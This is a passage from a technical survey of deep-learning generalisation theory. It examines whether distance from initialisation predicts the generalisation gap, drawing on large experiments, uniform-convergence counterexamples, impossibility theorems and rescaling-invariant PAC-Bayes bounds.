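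The average score stayed negative in further experiments. Over five repeats of the whole experiment it was again −0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.004. It was −0.27 when Jiang and colleagues stopped training earlier, at a loss of 0.1, and −0.22 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. But the plain τ on SVHN was +0.18, because the score for depth rose to +0.89 and depth had a large effect on the gap. Someone who looked only at that τ would have concluded that distance predicts the gap. The repeats and the SVHN runs brought the total to more than 10,000 trained networks.

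The negative scores might have been an artefact of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero and so away from their random starting values. Jiang and colleagues checked this by looking only at the networks trained without weight decay, and distance was still negatively correlated with the gap.

Training time is a more likely explanation. Networks that needed more steps to reach a loss of 0.1 also tended to have smaller gaps, with an average score of −0.28. When only dropout changed, the score was −0.86, close to the score for distance. The learning rate was the same in those comparisons, so the networks with more dropout had larger step budgets as well as smaller gaps. Hardt and colleagues' stability bounds would therefore be larger for the networks with smaller gaps.

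Depth is the exception because deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95% of pairs and, judging by the positive score, usually moved less, although they had more weights to move. The width score is almost identical to the score for counting parameters (−0.17), as it would be if the wider networks nearly always moved further. Nagarajan and Kolter, however, found that distance stays flat or falls with width in fully connected networks. The networks also differ in that Jiang and colleagues used batch normalisation and merged its scaling factors into the weights before measuring anything, so their distances include changes in those factors.

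### Distance compared with other measures

The same networks can be used to compare distance with other proposed predictors. The *parameter norm* is the length of the weight vector measured from zero. The path-norm in this experiment is also measured from zero, unlike Lei and Xie's. It is the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. *Sharpness* is how easily a change in the weights damages the network. The best version limits each weight's change to the same fraction of that weight's size, and measures the smallest fraction at which the most harmful change raises the training error to 10%. A smaller fraction means a sharper network.

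| Measure | Plain τ | Average over settings |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Parameter norm | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path-norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Best sharpness measure | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The bottom row is a baseline that uses the true generalisation gap with a little noise added. Averaged over settings, the sharpness measure did slightly better than this baseline.

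Predicting a smaller gap from more movement gives an average of +0.34, slightly better than the path-norm. This fits the view that the weights must move for a network to learn good features, but it is not a reliable rule either, because it gets three quarters of the depth comparisons wrong. We also can't conclude from the sign that movement causes the improvement, since dropout and weight decay probably shrink the gap in other ways and increase the distance as a side effect.

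Jiang and colleagues also computed how much knowing which of two networks moved further reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when up to two of their settings are already known. This score doesn't depend on whether moving further goes with a larger or a smaller gap. In the least favourable case, distance removed 1.3% of the uncertainty and the best sharpness measure removed 5.4%.

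The bounds in theorems combine distance with margins, spectral norms or the amount of noise the network tolerates, so a network could move further and still have a smaller bound. Jiang and colleagues tested such combinations too. A spectral bound for convolutional networks, which includes the margin and each layer's distance from its starting weights, scored −0.51, worse than distance alone. Measuring the layers from zero instead improved the score only to −0.43.

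The PAC-Bayes measures are a more direct test, because their main term is distance divided by the noise the network tolerates. The table gives the average score over the seven settings for two kinds of noise.

| Ingredients of the measure | Random noise | Most harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise tolerance alone | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Noise tolerance and length of the weights | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Noise tolerance and distance from initialisation | 0.07 | 0.25 |

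Adding distance from initialisation made the predictions much worse, while adding the length of the weights made almost no difference. The predictive power came from flatness. Dziugaite and Roy found that centring the prior on the initial weights gave much tighter bounds than centring it on zero, but their result concerns the size of the bound for one network, and tighter bounds can still rank networks in the wrong order.

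The networks in this experiment were all convolutional image classifiers, and small by today's standards. The results also depend on which settings vary. Three of the seven settings, dropout, learning rate and weight decay, are common ways to reduce overfitting, and they have the most negative scores. An experiment that varied more architectural settings, such as depth, could have produced a different average.

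### A measure that holds everywhere

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a good average can hide a theory's failures, such as when it predicts the effect of learning rate well but the effect of depth badly. The paper calls instead for a measure that predicts correctly in every case within a chosen range.

They trained convolutional networks with five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ran each of the 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds, and 300 of the 10,000 runs failed to reach the required loss. They used no dropout or weight decay, so neither could distort the comparison.

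An *environment* in this study is a change to one setting, for example from depth 2 to depth 3, with everything else fixed. There are ten runs before the change and ten after it, which give 100 pairs to compare. The *sign-error* is the share of those pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts whether the gap grows or shrinks. A sign-error of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The study judges each measure by its sign-error in its worst environment.

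Dziugaite and colleagues also removed pairs whose gaps differed by less than about two percentage points, because 10,000 test images are too few to tell such gaps apart. This matters most for width. Only 328 of the 4,000 environments in which width changed remained, because widening these networks hardly changed their gaps. Much of a measure's apparent success or failure on width in earlier work may therefore have been noise.

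The study tested 24 measures, including distance from initialisation divided by √m, where m is the number of training examples. Every measure predicted the wrong direction for all the pairs in at least one environment. Most measures handled changes in training-set size well, and measures based on the size of the weights did better than the others on changes in learning rate. Some flatness measures predicted correctly in a large share of the depth environments but failed completely in others, mostly on CIFAR-10. On SVHN alone, the path-norm predicted the right direction for every change of depth.

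A single failure among thousands of environments is weak grounds for rejecting a measure, and Dziugaite and colleagues used such failures as a first step in finding where each measure works. The two studies also disagreed on some averages. On CIFAR-10, no measure in the 2020 study did much better than chance at predicting the effect of depth, although several had done well in 2019. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout and none of the later ones did, so a conclusion about depth can depend on a setting that nobody was studying.

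They also explained why a quantity in a valid bound need not cause good generalisation. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that chooses the shortest weight vector separating the classes by a fixed margin. A bound on its error can depend on the length of that vector, and may follow the error closely across datasets. But doubling the vector after training changes none of the classifier's predictions. The length results from the data and the training rule, and is informative only if nobody changes it directly. Distance from initialisation could be informative in the same limited way.

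### Predictors tested in 2025 and 2026

The path-norm and sharpness both predicted the gap much better than distance did in 2019, but later work has found problems with both. *Position* trained a 50-layer residual network on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with different optimisers and learning rates. With SGD, the path-norm fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about a million times smaller for small training sets, and it both rose and fell as the set grew. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

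Sharpness has had similar failures. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between the ordinary sharpness measure and the gap in GPT-2, a small language model, trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) also found a negative correlation for sharpness, in image models fine-tuned on blended pairs of images. It analysed the training recipes separately because each one, like dropout, shifts both the gap and the measures. The paper's own measure, which describes how simple the network's function is, correlated positively with the gap. On an 18-layer residual network, the length of the weights correlated negatively with the gap.

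In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) used three convolutional architectures to repeat the 2019 and 2020 tests on CIFAR-10 and extend them to corrupted versions of its test images. The measures tested included distances from initialisation, but the best individual measures were based on sharpness and on how strongly the loss responds to changes in the input image. No family of measures was reliable throughout, and a measure that worked on clean images did not necessarily work on corrupted ones.

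Most other recent predictors do not use movement either:

- *Flatness After All?* (2025) counts, roughly, the number of directions in weight space to which the trained model is sensitive. This count reached a rank correlation of 0.84 with the gap.
- Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, measure the angle between each example's gradient and the current weights of the last layer. They use it to decide when to stop training without holding back any validation data.
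- *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) finds that a classical statistical criterion follows the gap well only in networks close to lazy training.
- The marginal-likelihood bound favoured by *Position* asks how likely random weights are to fit the training set. It correctly ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty, and it rose smoothly with label noise. Since it never looks at the trained weights, it cannot register any effect of the optimiser or of feature learning.

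The studies that do measure movement use the shape of the path rather than the straight-line distance. Dupuis and colleagues found that the complexity of the path near the end of training correlated very well with the gap in diffusion models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* also tested a measure of the path's shape and found stable correlations, but a new measure that needs only the current weights did as well or better. According to *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026), recent measures based on fractal geometry also no longer use the path and are instead computed by slightly perturbing the final weights, which takes much less computation.

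*The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2025) also follows training, but tracks changes in the loss instead of the weights, and reports accurate estimates of the gap across several architectures and datasets. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* uses how far a network's outputs move on training examples to predict how far they move on test examples. In one experiment the predicted and actual movements had a correlation of 0.991, although the network's tangent kernel had changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size. These results concern changes in the network's function, and the weights could move a long way without changing that function.

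The table shows how distance and the gap change with each setting. The label noise row comes from the experiments on the capacity argument, and the sample size row comes from work on how distance grows with more data. The other rows come from Jiang and colleagues, and the width row also draws on the earlier studies of fully connected networks.

| What increases | Distance | Gap | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
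| Width | Flat or falling in fully connected networks, probably rising in convolutional ones | Falls slightly | Mixed and weak |
| Depth | Usually falls | Falls | Same |
| Label noise | Rises | Rises | Same |
| Sample size | Rises | Falls | Opposite |
| Learning rate | Rises | Falls | Opposite |
| Dropout | Rises | Falls | Opposite |

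## Why distance grows with more data

The generalisation gap shrinks as the training set grows, so a bound that explains the gap should shrink too. Even the parameter-count bound √(p/m), though useless for large networks, falls as the number of examples m rises. Bounds built on distance replace the parameter count with quantities measured after training. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found that these quantities can grow with m, fast enough to make some bounds rise with more data. They argued that the problem lies in uniform convergence itself.

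### The sample-size experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer fully connected networks of width 1,024 on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST digits. They used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per step. As in their earlier MNIST runs, they stopped training once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

As the number of training examples, m, increased by a factor of 256, the test error fell as m^−0.43, or about elevenfold, while the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as m^0.4, or about ninefold. The spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar bound that uses Euclidean distance both grew at least as fast as m^0.68, or about 43-fold.

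Distance alone would not have made the bounds rise, because m^0.4 divided by √m still falls slowly. The other factor in the numerator is the product of the layers' spectral norms, which grew roughly in proportion to m. For D layers of width H and inputs of length one, the Euclidean version of the bound is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{D\sqrt{H}}{\gamma\sqrt m}\;\prod_{i=1}^{D}\|W_i\|_\sigma\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{\|W_i-W_i^0\|^2}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^2}}$$

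where γ is the margin and W_i⁰ is layer i's initial matrix. Suppose all five layers had grown alike. Each spectral norm would then grow as m^0.2, and each layer's distance divided by its spectral norm would also grow as m^0.2. The numerator would grow as m^1.2 and the bound as m^0.7, close to the measured rate. In the real networks, the first layer grew the most.

The growth is easiest to understand in a linear model, where each new example adds a condition that a perfect fit has to meet. The distance to the nearest perfect fit can therefore grow or stay the same, but it cannot shrink. How much it grows depends on the labels. If they follow a linear rule, the distance stays below a fixed number for any amount of data, by the result of Arora and colleagues. If every example needs its own change to the weights, perpendicular to all the others, the squared lengths of these changes add up and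 the distance grows as √m. The measured exponent of 0.4 is closer to the second case.

Part of the growth also comes from the noise in SGD. Nagarajan and Kolter found that, with 16,384 examples, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds about a hundredfold, because the weights moved further. The bounds behaved better with larger batches and with fewer layers. The table gives the measured exponents and what they imply for 256 times as much data.

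| Network | Test error | Bounds | Bounds with 256 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batches of 1 | m^−0.43 | m^0.68 | 43 times as large |
| Five layers, batches of 32 | m^−0.44 | m^−0.23 | 0.28 times as large |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | m^−0.35 | m^−0.066 | 0.69 times as large |

Even in the better cases, the bounds fell much more slowly than the error. The problem also persisted at different widths, with exponents of 0.94 at 128 units and 0.79 at 2,000. Under squared loss instead of cross-entropy, the distance still grew as m^0.35. Dividing by the median margin instead of 10 slowed the growth of the bounds, but they still grew as m^0.48, and this choice counts half the training examples as errors.

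Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether the growth comes from centring the ball on the random start. They trained two networks from the same start on two independent training sets. The final weights ended further apart as the sets grew, at a rate similar to that of the distance from initialisation. If two end points are a distance d apart, no centre is closer than d/2 to both, so no reference point fixed before seeing the data can remove the growth. Training on the same examples in a different order had a similar effect. Yet every network on the straight line between the two end points had the same test error as the end points. More data had widened the region of good networks, and a ball that covers a wider region gives a larger bound.

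A bound can also shrink too slowly even when the distance does not grow. *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning* gives a toy problem with only two possible inputs, which are equally likely and perpendicular to each other. A model fails only if every example in its training set is the same input. With 20 examples, this happens in about two of every million training sets. Weight-norm bounds shrink only as 1/√m, where m is the number of examples, and for 20 examples this factor is 0.22 before any constants.

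### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

A ball contains many networks that SGD would never find, so a defender of the capacity argument can object that it is too crude a class. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore considered the smallest useful class, which contains only the classifiers that the algorithm outputs on typical training sets from the given data source. If the bound is vacuous even for this class, choosing a better norm or centre for the ball cannot help.

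Their example is a linear classifier with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has a few signal dimensions and D noise dimensions, with D much larger than m. In the signal dimensions an example with label y equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise part n consists of D independent normal numbers with variance 32/D, so its length is about 5.7. The weights start at zero and take one gradient step of size one per example, in the direction that raises y f(x). They end at

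$$w_{\text{signal}}=2m\,u,\qquad w_{\text{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,n_i$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions. The signal weights point along the true rule. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its label.

| Input with label y | Output from signal | Output from noise | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
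| New example | 4y | random, about ±1 | Right, except about once in 25,000 |
| Training example | 4y | 32y, give or take 1 | Right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4y | −32y, give or take 1 | Wrong |

The noise output is large on a training example because w_noise contains that example's own noise vector, whose dot product with itself is about 32. A new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to everything stored in the weights.

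The weight vector has length 6√m, which is also its distance from initialisation. The standard Rademacher bound is twice this distance times the input length, divided by √m and by the margin of 36. As long as D grows with m, the bound is about 1.9 for any m, because the growth in distance exactly cancels the benefit of more data. This happens even though the labels contain no errors and the classifier is almost perfect.

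The argument against every other uniform bound starts from the fact that such a bound may fail on a fraction δ of all possible training sets, here at most a quarter, but must hold on the rest.

1. Take a training set S and reverse the noise of every example, keeping the signal and the label. Call the result S′. Since normal noise is symmetric, S′ is exactly as probable as S.
2. For almost every S, the classifier trained on S has a test error below some tiny ε, and it gets every example in S′ wrong.
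3. The bound ignores S with probability at most one quarter, and S′ with probability at most one quarter. So in nearly half of all draws or more, it ignores neither, and the classifier also behaves as in step 2.
4. For such a draw, the classifier trained on S belongs to the class, and S′ is one of the data sets on which the bound must hold. Its error is 100% on S′ and below ε on new data, so the bound must be at least 1 − ε.

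Ignoring the bad data sets does not work because every typical data set is bad for some classifier in the class. S and S′, for example, are each bad for the classifier trained on the other. The same reasoning applies to bounds that give each classifier its own value, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in this setting.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a real ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the number of training examples m grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell as 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label. The moved points have the same distribution as fresh data, yet the network got all of them wrong, even when there were 60,000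 of them. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with small distortions around the training points where new data almost never fall.

The result concerns one algorithm on one data source, whereas learnability requires success on every data source. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that the result therefore does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it.

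### Replies

The failure on S′ is in the harmless direction, because the classifier does worse on S′ than on new data, and a guarantee only has to rule out a classifier that does worse on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their proof does not cover a purely one-sided bound, but they knew of no technique that produces one.

Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, closed much of this gap on essentially the same linear problem. They require a bound to hold whichever way the signal vector u points, because whoever designs the bound would not know the direction in advance. In the example above, suppose the true signal vector is −u and the training set has the same noise and labels as S. The classifier trained on S outputs −4y + 32y on these training examples and gets them all right, but it gets almost every new example wrong. A class that must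 contain the typical classifiers for both directions therefore has no useful one-sided bound either.

Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work when gradient descent runs with an explicit penalty such as weight decay. This exception matters in practice, but networks also generalise without weight decay, and that is the case that most needs explaining. A penalty doesn't make uniform convergence work in the linear example either, since Glasgow and colleagues note that regularisation cannot remove the memorised noise in their setting.

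A different reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to another predictor. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate Q that resembles the trained classifier h but depends less on the training data. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$\text{gap}(h)=\big[\text{test}(h)-\text{test}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{test}(Q)-\text{train}(Q)\big]+\big[\text{train}(Q)-\text{train}(h)\big]$$

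Uniform convergence only has to limit the middle part. One of their examples has inputs of 100 bits, labelled by whether at most half the bits are ones. The classifier is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training inputs, where every bit is flipped. It makes no training errors and practically no test errors, but any uniform bound on a class that contains it is close to 1, for the same reason as before. The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. With 10,000 training inputs, their bound on the expected gap is 0.14 when k is 20 and 0.00013 when k is 30.

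Negrea and colleagues also analysed linear regression with noisy labels, where the surrogate is the fit to the same data without the noise. After a reader found an error, they narrowed their theorem for this case to the conditions under which earlier work had already proved good generalisation. In both examples, someone who knows the problem has to choose the surrogate and show separately that it predicts like the original. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) criticises the replies in general for needing either a surrogate or a restricted problem. Nagarajan and Kolter had anticipated part of this criticism. Setting the noise weights to zero in their linear example gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but that bound would not fully explain why the original classifier works.

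Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, changed the class instead. Their bound covers only predictors that fit the given training set perfectly. The classifier trained on S gets S′ completely wrong, so it no longer counts when S′ is the training set, and step 4 fails. They proved a bound of this kind for linear regression on normally distributed inputs, with more dimensions than examples. Up to corrections that vanish as m grows, every perfect fit of length at most B satisfies

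$$\text{test loss}\;\le\;\frac{B^2\,T}{m}$$

where T is the average squared length of an input. When the data have many weak directions, the shortest perfect fit has a length of at most about ‖w*‖ + σ√(m/T), where w* is the true weight vector and σ² is the variance of the label noise. With ‖w*‖ = 1, σ = 0.5 and T = 100, the length is about 6 for 10,000 examples and 51 for a million. The bound nevertheless falls from 0.36 to 0.26, against a best possible loss of 0.25. In this setting the growth of the weights is the price of memorising label noise, and the bound charges exactly the right amount for it.

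But the bound matches the true loss only if the constant in front is exactly one. A bound twice as large would level off at 0.5, double the true loss. Koehler and colleagues prove the exact constant only for normally distributed data, though they expect it to hold more widely. Glasgow and colleagues note that other researchers have shown that bounds covering all short perfect fits can still be loose for the shortest one.

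Explaining why Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier generalises takes the same precision. Its margin is very nearly the largest possible for the length of its weight vector. A classifier that keeps only the noise weights still gets every training example right, with about 94% of that margin, but does no better than chance on new data. A bound that only improves in proportion to the margin cannot distinguish the two classifiers. Glasgow and colleagues proved that, when the signal is strong enough, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum generalises well. They proved a similar result for a two-layer network learning a quadratic rule, outside the lazy regime. Their proofs use arguments specific to these data sources instead of uniform convergence.

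Distance can still be useful at a fixed sample size. Lei and Xie's bounds below 1 still hold, as do the much smaller PAC-Bayes bounds on noisy networks. But Lei and Xie varied the width and not the training set size, and their bound tracks the test error only if the path-norm hardly grows with m.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm and the data source

Nagarajan and Kolter showed that one proof method fails on a specific problem. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues asked whether any formula, however derived, could be tight for every algorithm and every data source. They considered formulas that use only the training set, the trained model and the class it comes from.

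Suppose a class of functions can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way, a coin toss sets each true label, and the training set covers at most 500 of the inputs. One algorithm happens to always output the true labelling, so its error is zero. Another picks at random among the labellings that fit the training set. It gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong, an error of at least 25%. In both cases the formula is given a training set and a labelling that fits it, and nothing in them shows which algorithm was used. Its estimate must therefore be at least 12.5 percentage points off for one of the two.

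Under the general theorem, if a class can label d inputs in every possible way and the training set has at most d/2 examples, any such formula is off by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases. Gastpar and colleagues place bounds based on spectral norms, path-norms and sharpness in this group, though they acknowledge that other researchers may classify them differently. Distance from a starting point fixed in advance uses the same ingredients, so it seems to belong there too.

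A formula that also takes the algorithm into account can do better, within limits. Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for classes of rules too rich for any algorithm to learn in full from the available data. If an algorithm learns some part of such a class well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on every data source. In one example with 11 labels, the algorithms are biased towards a subset of the linear rules in modular arithmetic. Their true error is always either 0 or about 91%, and any estimate is off by about 45 points at least 40% of the time, compared with half the time for a coin flip between the two values. An algorithm does well when the true rule lies in that subset, but the training data cannot always show whether it does.

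These theorems cover many possible labellings, most of them unlike the labels of real photographs, so they do not rule out a tight bound for SGD on natural images. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound state either the data sources on which it is tight or what the algorithm cannot learn. Koehler and colleagues' bound meets the first condition because it assumes normally distributed inputs.

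By September 2026 the question was still open for practical networks. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) list both impossibility results among the negative evidence and Dziugaite and Roy's non-vacuous bounds among the positive. They add that a bound on the generalisation gap would not explain why networks fit new problems well.

One recent answer gives up distance and class-wide bounds together. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give every trained network its own complexity, computed from the features it has learned. For a fully connected network whose layer l has width H_l, their bound on the gap is, up to constants and logarithms,

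$$\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^{D}(H_l+H_{l-1})\,r_l}$$

where r_l is roughly the number of directions that the inputs to layer l occupy across the training set. A single 1,024 × 1,024 layer with 60,000 examples contributes about 5.9 if its inputs use all 1,024 directions and 0.58 if they use 10. The formula contains neither the initial weights nor the distance moved, and it falls as 1/√m if the features stay equally compressed as the data grow. In experiments by Li and Xu, the complexity fell as networks became larger, and most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 compressed to almost no effective directions.

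The formula does not help with Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier, which has no hidden layer to compress its million noise dimensions. The version of the theorem that holds without further conditions depends partly on how the features behave over the whole data distribution, which nobody observes. To compute the bound from the training set alone, one has to assume that the training examples reveal the same feature directions as new data would. Li and Xu leave open the question of when trained networks satisfy this assumption.

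## Whether distance describes the function or only its weights

A network's error on new data depends only on the function it computes, but its distance from initialisation depends on its weights, and many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. Swapping hidden units, for example, changes the weights but not the function. Dziugaite and Roy dealt with this by measuring distance from the random initialisation. The weights of a ReLU network can also be rescaled between layers without changing the function, and measuring from initialisation does not solve that problem.

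### One function at many distances

A network with a single ReLU unit has an input weight w and an output weight a. If w is positive, the output is awx for a positive input x and zero for a negative one, so the function depends only on the product aw. Suppose training starts at (a, w) = (1, 1) and ends at (2, 2), a distance of 1.41. Dividing a by ten and multiplying w by ten gives (0.2, 20). The product is still 4, so the function is the same, but the distance from the start is about 19. Increasing the factor can make this distance arbitrarily large.

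Multiplying the incoming weights of any hidden unit in a ReLU network by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to criticise sharpness as a predictor of generalisation. They proved that any minimum of the loss with nonzero curvature can be rescaled to make its curvature as large as one chooses. For a single unit with incoming weight w, outgoing weight a, squared loss, input 1 and target 4, the largest curvature is a² + w², which is 8 at (2, 2) and about 400 at (0.2, 20). They concluded that one can infer little about generalisation from flatness without also specifying how the weights represent the function. The same objection applies to distance, because rescaling also changes how far the weights are from their starting point.

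Rescaling can loosen a PAC-Bayes bound by increasing both the distance and the network's sensitivity to noise. The divergence in the bound is the squared distance divided by twice the noise variance. In the example, rescaling makes the squared distance 181 times as large. It also makes the network 50 times as sensitive to noise, so the variance has to be 50 times smaller to keep the training loss the same. The divergence therefore rises about 9,000-fold, although the network without noise computes the same function as before.

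A short distance still limits the function. Any weights within a distance r of (1, 1) have a product of at most (1 + r/√2)², so a move of 1.41 cannot give a slope above 4. Nagarajan proves that the distance similarly limits the size of a deep ReLU network's output, and of its gradient with respect to the weights, at any width. But a long distance does not imply a large change in the function. The network at (0.2, 20) has a slope of 4, although the limit at its distance of 19 is about 209.

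### Normalisation layers and Adam

Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each unit's input so that it has a fixed mean and spread over the batch. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten, the input's mean and spread also grow tenfold, and the normalisation cancels the change. The length of these weights therefore has no effect on the output, even if the outgoing weights stay unchanged.

*Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) explains that the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector because the loss does not change along that vector's direction. By Pythagoras, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and gradient g changes the squared length from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖². Without weight decay, the weights get longer at every step, and this growth in length adds to the distance but does not change the function.

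The length of a normalised layer's weights does affect training. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) shows that making the weights ten times as long makes their gradient ten times smaller. According to *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018), multiplying the initial weights by C is equivalent to dividing their learning rate by C². If we start the normalised layers with weights ten times as long and raise their learning rate 100-fold, every step is ten times as long as in the original run, and the two runs compute the same function throughout. But the weights move ten times as far in the second run, without any rescaling after training.

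Jiang and colleagues merged the normalisation into the weights before measuring, citing Dinh and colleagues' argument as the reason. Merging removes the ambiguity that normalisation creates, but it leaves an ordinary ReLU network, in which one can still multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and divide its outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the function.

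Euclidean distance is also not a neutral way to compare optimisers. It suits gradient descent, which finds the nearest fit by that measure in a linear model. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so all the weights move by similar amounts. Suppose a linear model with 10,000 weights has to raise one output by 1, and the output's gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.001 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves the weights a Euclidean distance of 0.995, almost all of it in the one sensitive weight. An optimiser that moves every weight equally has to change each by 0.091, a Euclidean distance of 9.1. Measured by the largest change in any single weight, however, gradient descent moves about eleven times as far as the other optimiser.

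Normalisation makes the two kinds of optimiser less distinct. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) shows that normalisation layers make training behave much like RMSProp, another adaptive method.

### Measures that rescaling does not change

One fix is to measure distance between products of weights along paths through the network, instead of between individual weights. A path runs from an input to an output through one unit in each layer. Rescaling a unit on the path multiplies one weight and divides the next by the same factor, so the product stays the same. In the one-unit example, the product goes from 1 to 4 whether training ends at (2, 2) or (0.2, 20). *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses a distance between such products to bound how much the outputs of two networks can differ.

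A real network has too many products to list. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) puts the number of paths in an 18-layer residual network at about 10⁵³. But a single pass through the network is enough to compute the sum of the squared products, which is the path-norm that Jiang and colleagues tested. It correlated positively with the generalisation gap for all seven settings they varied, but distance did so only for depth. Their path-norm measures size relative to zero, so this result isn't evidence about movement. Lei and Xie's path-norm does measure movement, but rescaling still changes it, from 2 at (2, 2) to 3.8 at (0.2, 20) and 16 at (20, 0.2).

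Another repair replaces lengths with angles. *Norm matters* (2018) points out that when a layer's output does not depend on the scale of its weights, the important property of a weight vector is its direction. Layer rotation applies this idea by measuring the cosine distance between a layer's initial and current weights. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer found that more rotation was associated with better accuracy, the opposite of what the distance theory predicts. In networks without normalisation, angles miss changes in scale that affect the output. For example, changing two weights in successive layers from (1, 1) to (2, 2) quadruples the output without rotating either weight. Layer rotation can also be nonzero when the function has not changed, because it treats a whole layer as one vector. If a layer has two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), scaling the first unit's incoming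 weights up tenfold and its outgoing weights down to match gives a rotation of 0.23. Measuring the angle for each unit separately avoids this.

The third repair makes the noise on each weight proportional to that weight's size. Rescaling a unit then rescales its noise too, and the noisy outputs stay the same. For example, raising both weights by 10% takes the product from 4 to 4.84 at both (2, 2) and (0.2, 20). Jiang and colleagues tried this because noise of a fixed size flips the sign of many small weights. The scaling gave the best sharpness measure in their experiment when applied to the most harmful change to the weights, but it lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.32 when applied to random noise.

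Scaling the noise to the size of each weight stops rescaling from changing the flatness, but rescaling still changes the distance. With noise as large as each weight, the final weights (2, 2) are 0.71 noise units from the start, and (0.2, 20) are 4.1 units away. This difference is smaller than it was without scaling the noise, but it remains because rescaling moves the final weights but not the starting point.

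### PAC-Bayes bounds without the rescalings

Rouchouse and colleagues removed the effect of rescaling from the PAC-Bayes bound itself. They map each set of weights to its path products together with the signs of the weights. Rescaled copies of a network all map to the same point, which determines the function. Passing two distributions through the same map never increases the KL divergence between them, since merging outcomes cannot make the distributions easier to tell apart. The proof of McAllester's bound still works after the mapping, so the new bound is valid and never looser than the old one.

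The mapped divergence is too hard to compute, even when the prior and posterior are normal distributions. A product of normal variables is not normal, and paths that share a weight have dependent products. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore look for the best rescaling of the original distributions. Rescaling every network in the posterior changes none of their predictions, so one may choose whichever rescaling brings the posterior closest to the prior. They prove that

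$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{mapped}}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random rescaling}}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}_{\text{fixed rescaling}}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$$

In the second term, the rescaling factors may be random and depend on the weights. In the third, the one they can compute, each hidden unit has one fixed factor. For a normal prior centred on zero, they show that exactly one choice of factors gives the smallest divergence. Their algorithm adjusts one unit's factor at a time with an explicit formula and always converges to that choice.

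For the single unit at (a, w), with posterior noise of standard deviation σ on both weights, the formula multiplies w and divides a by λ, where

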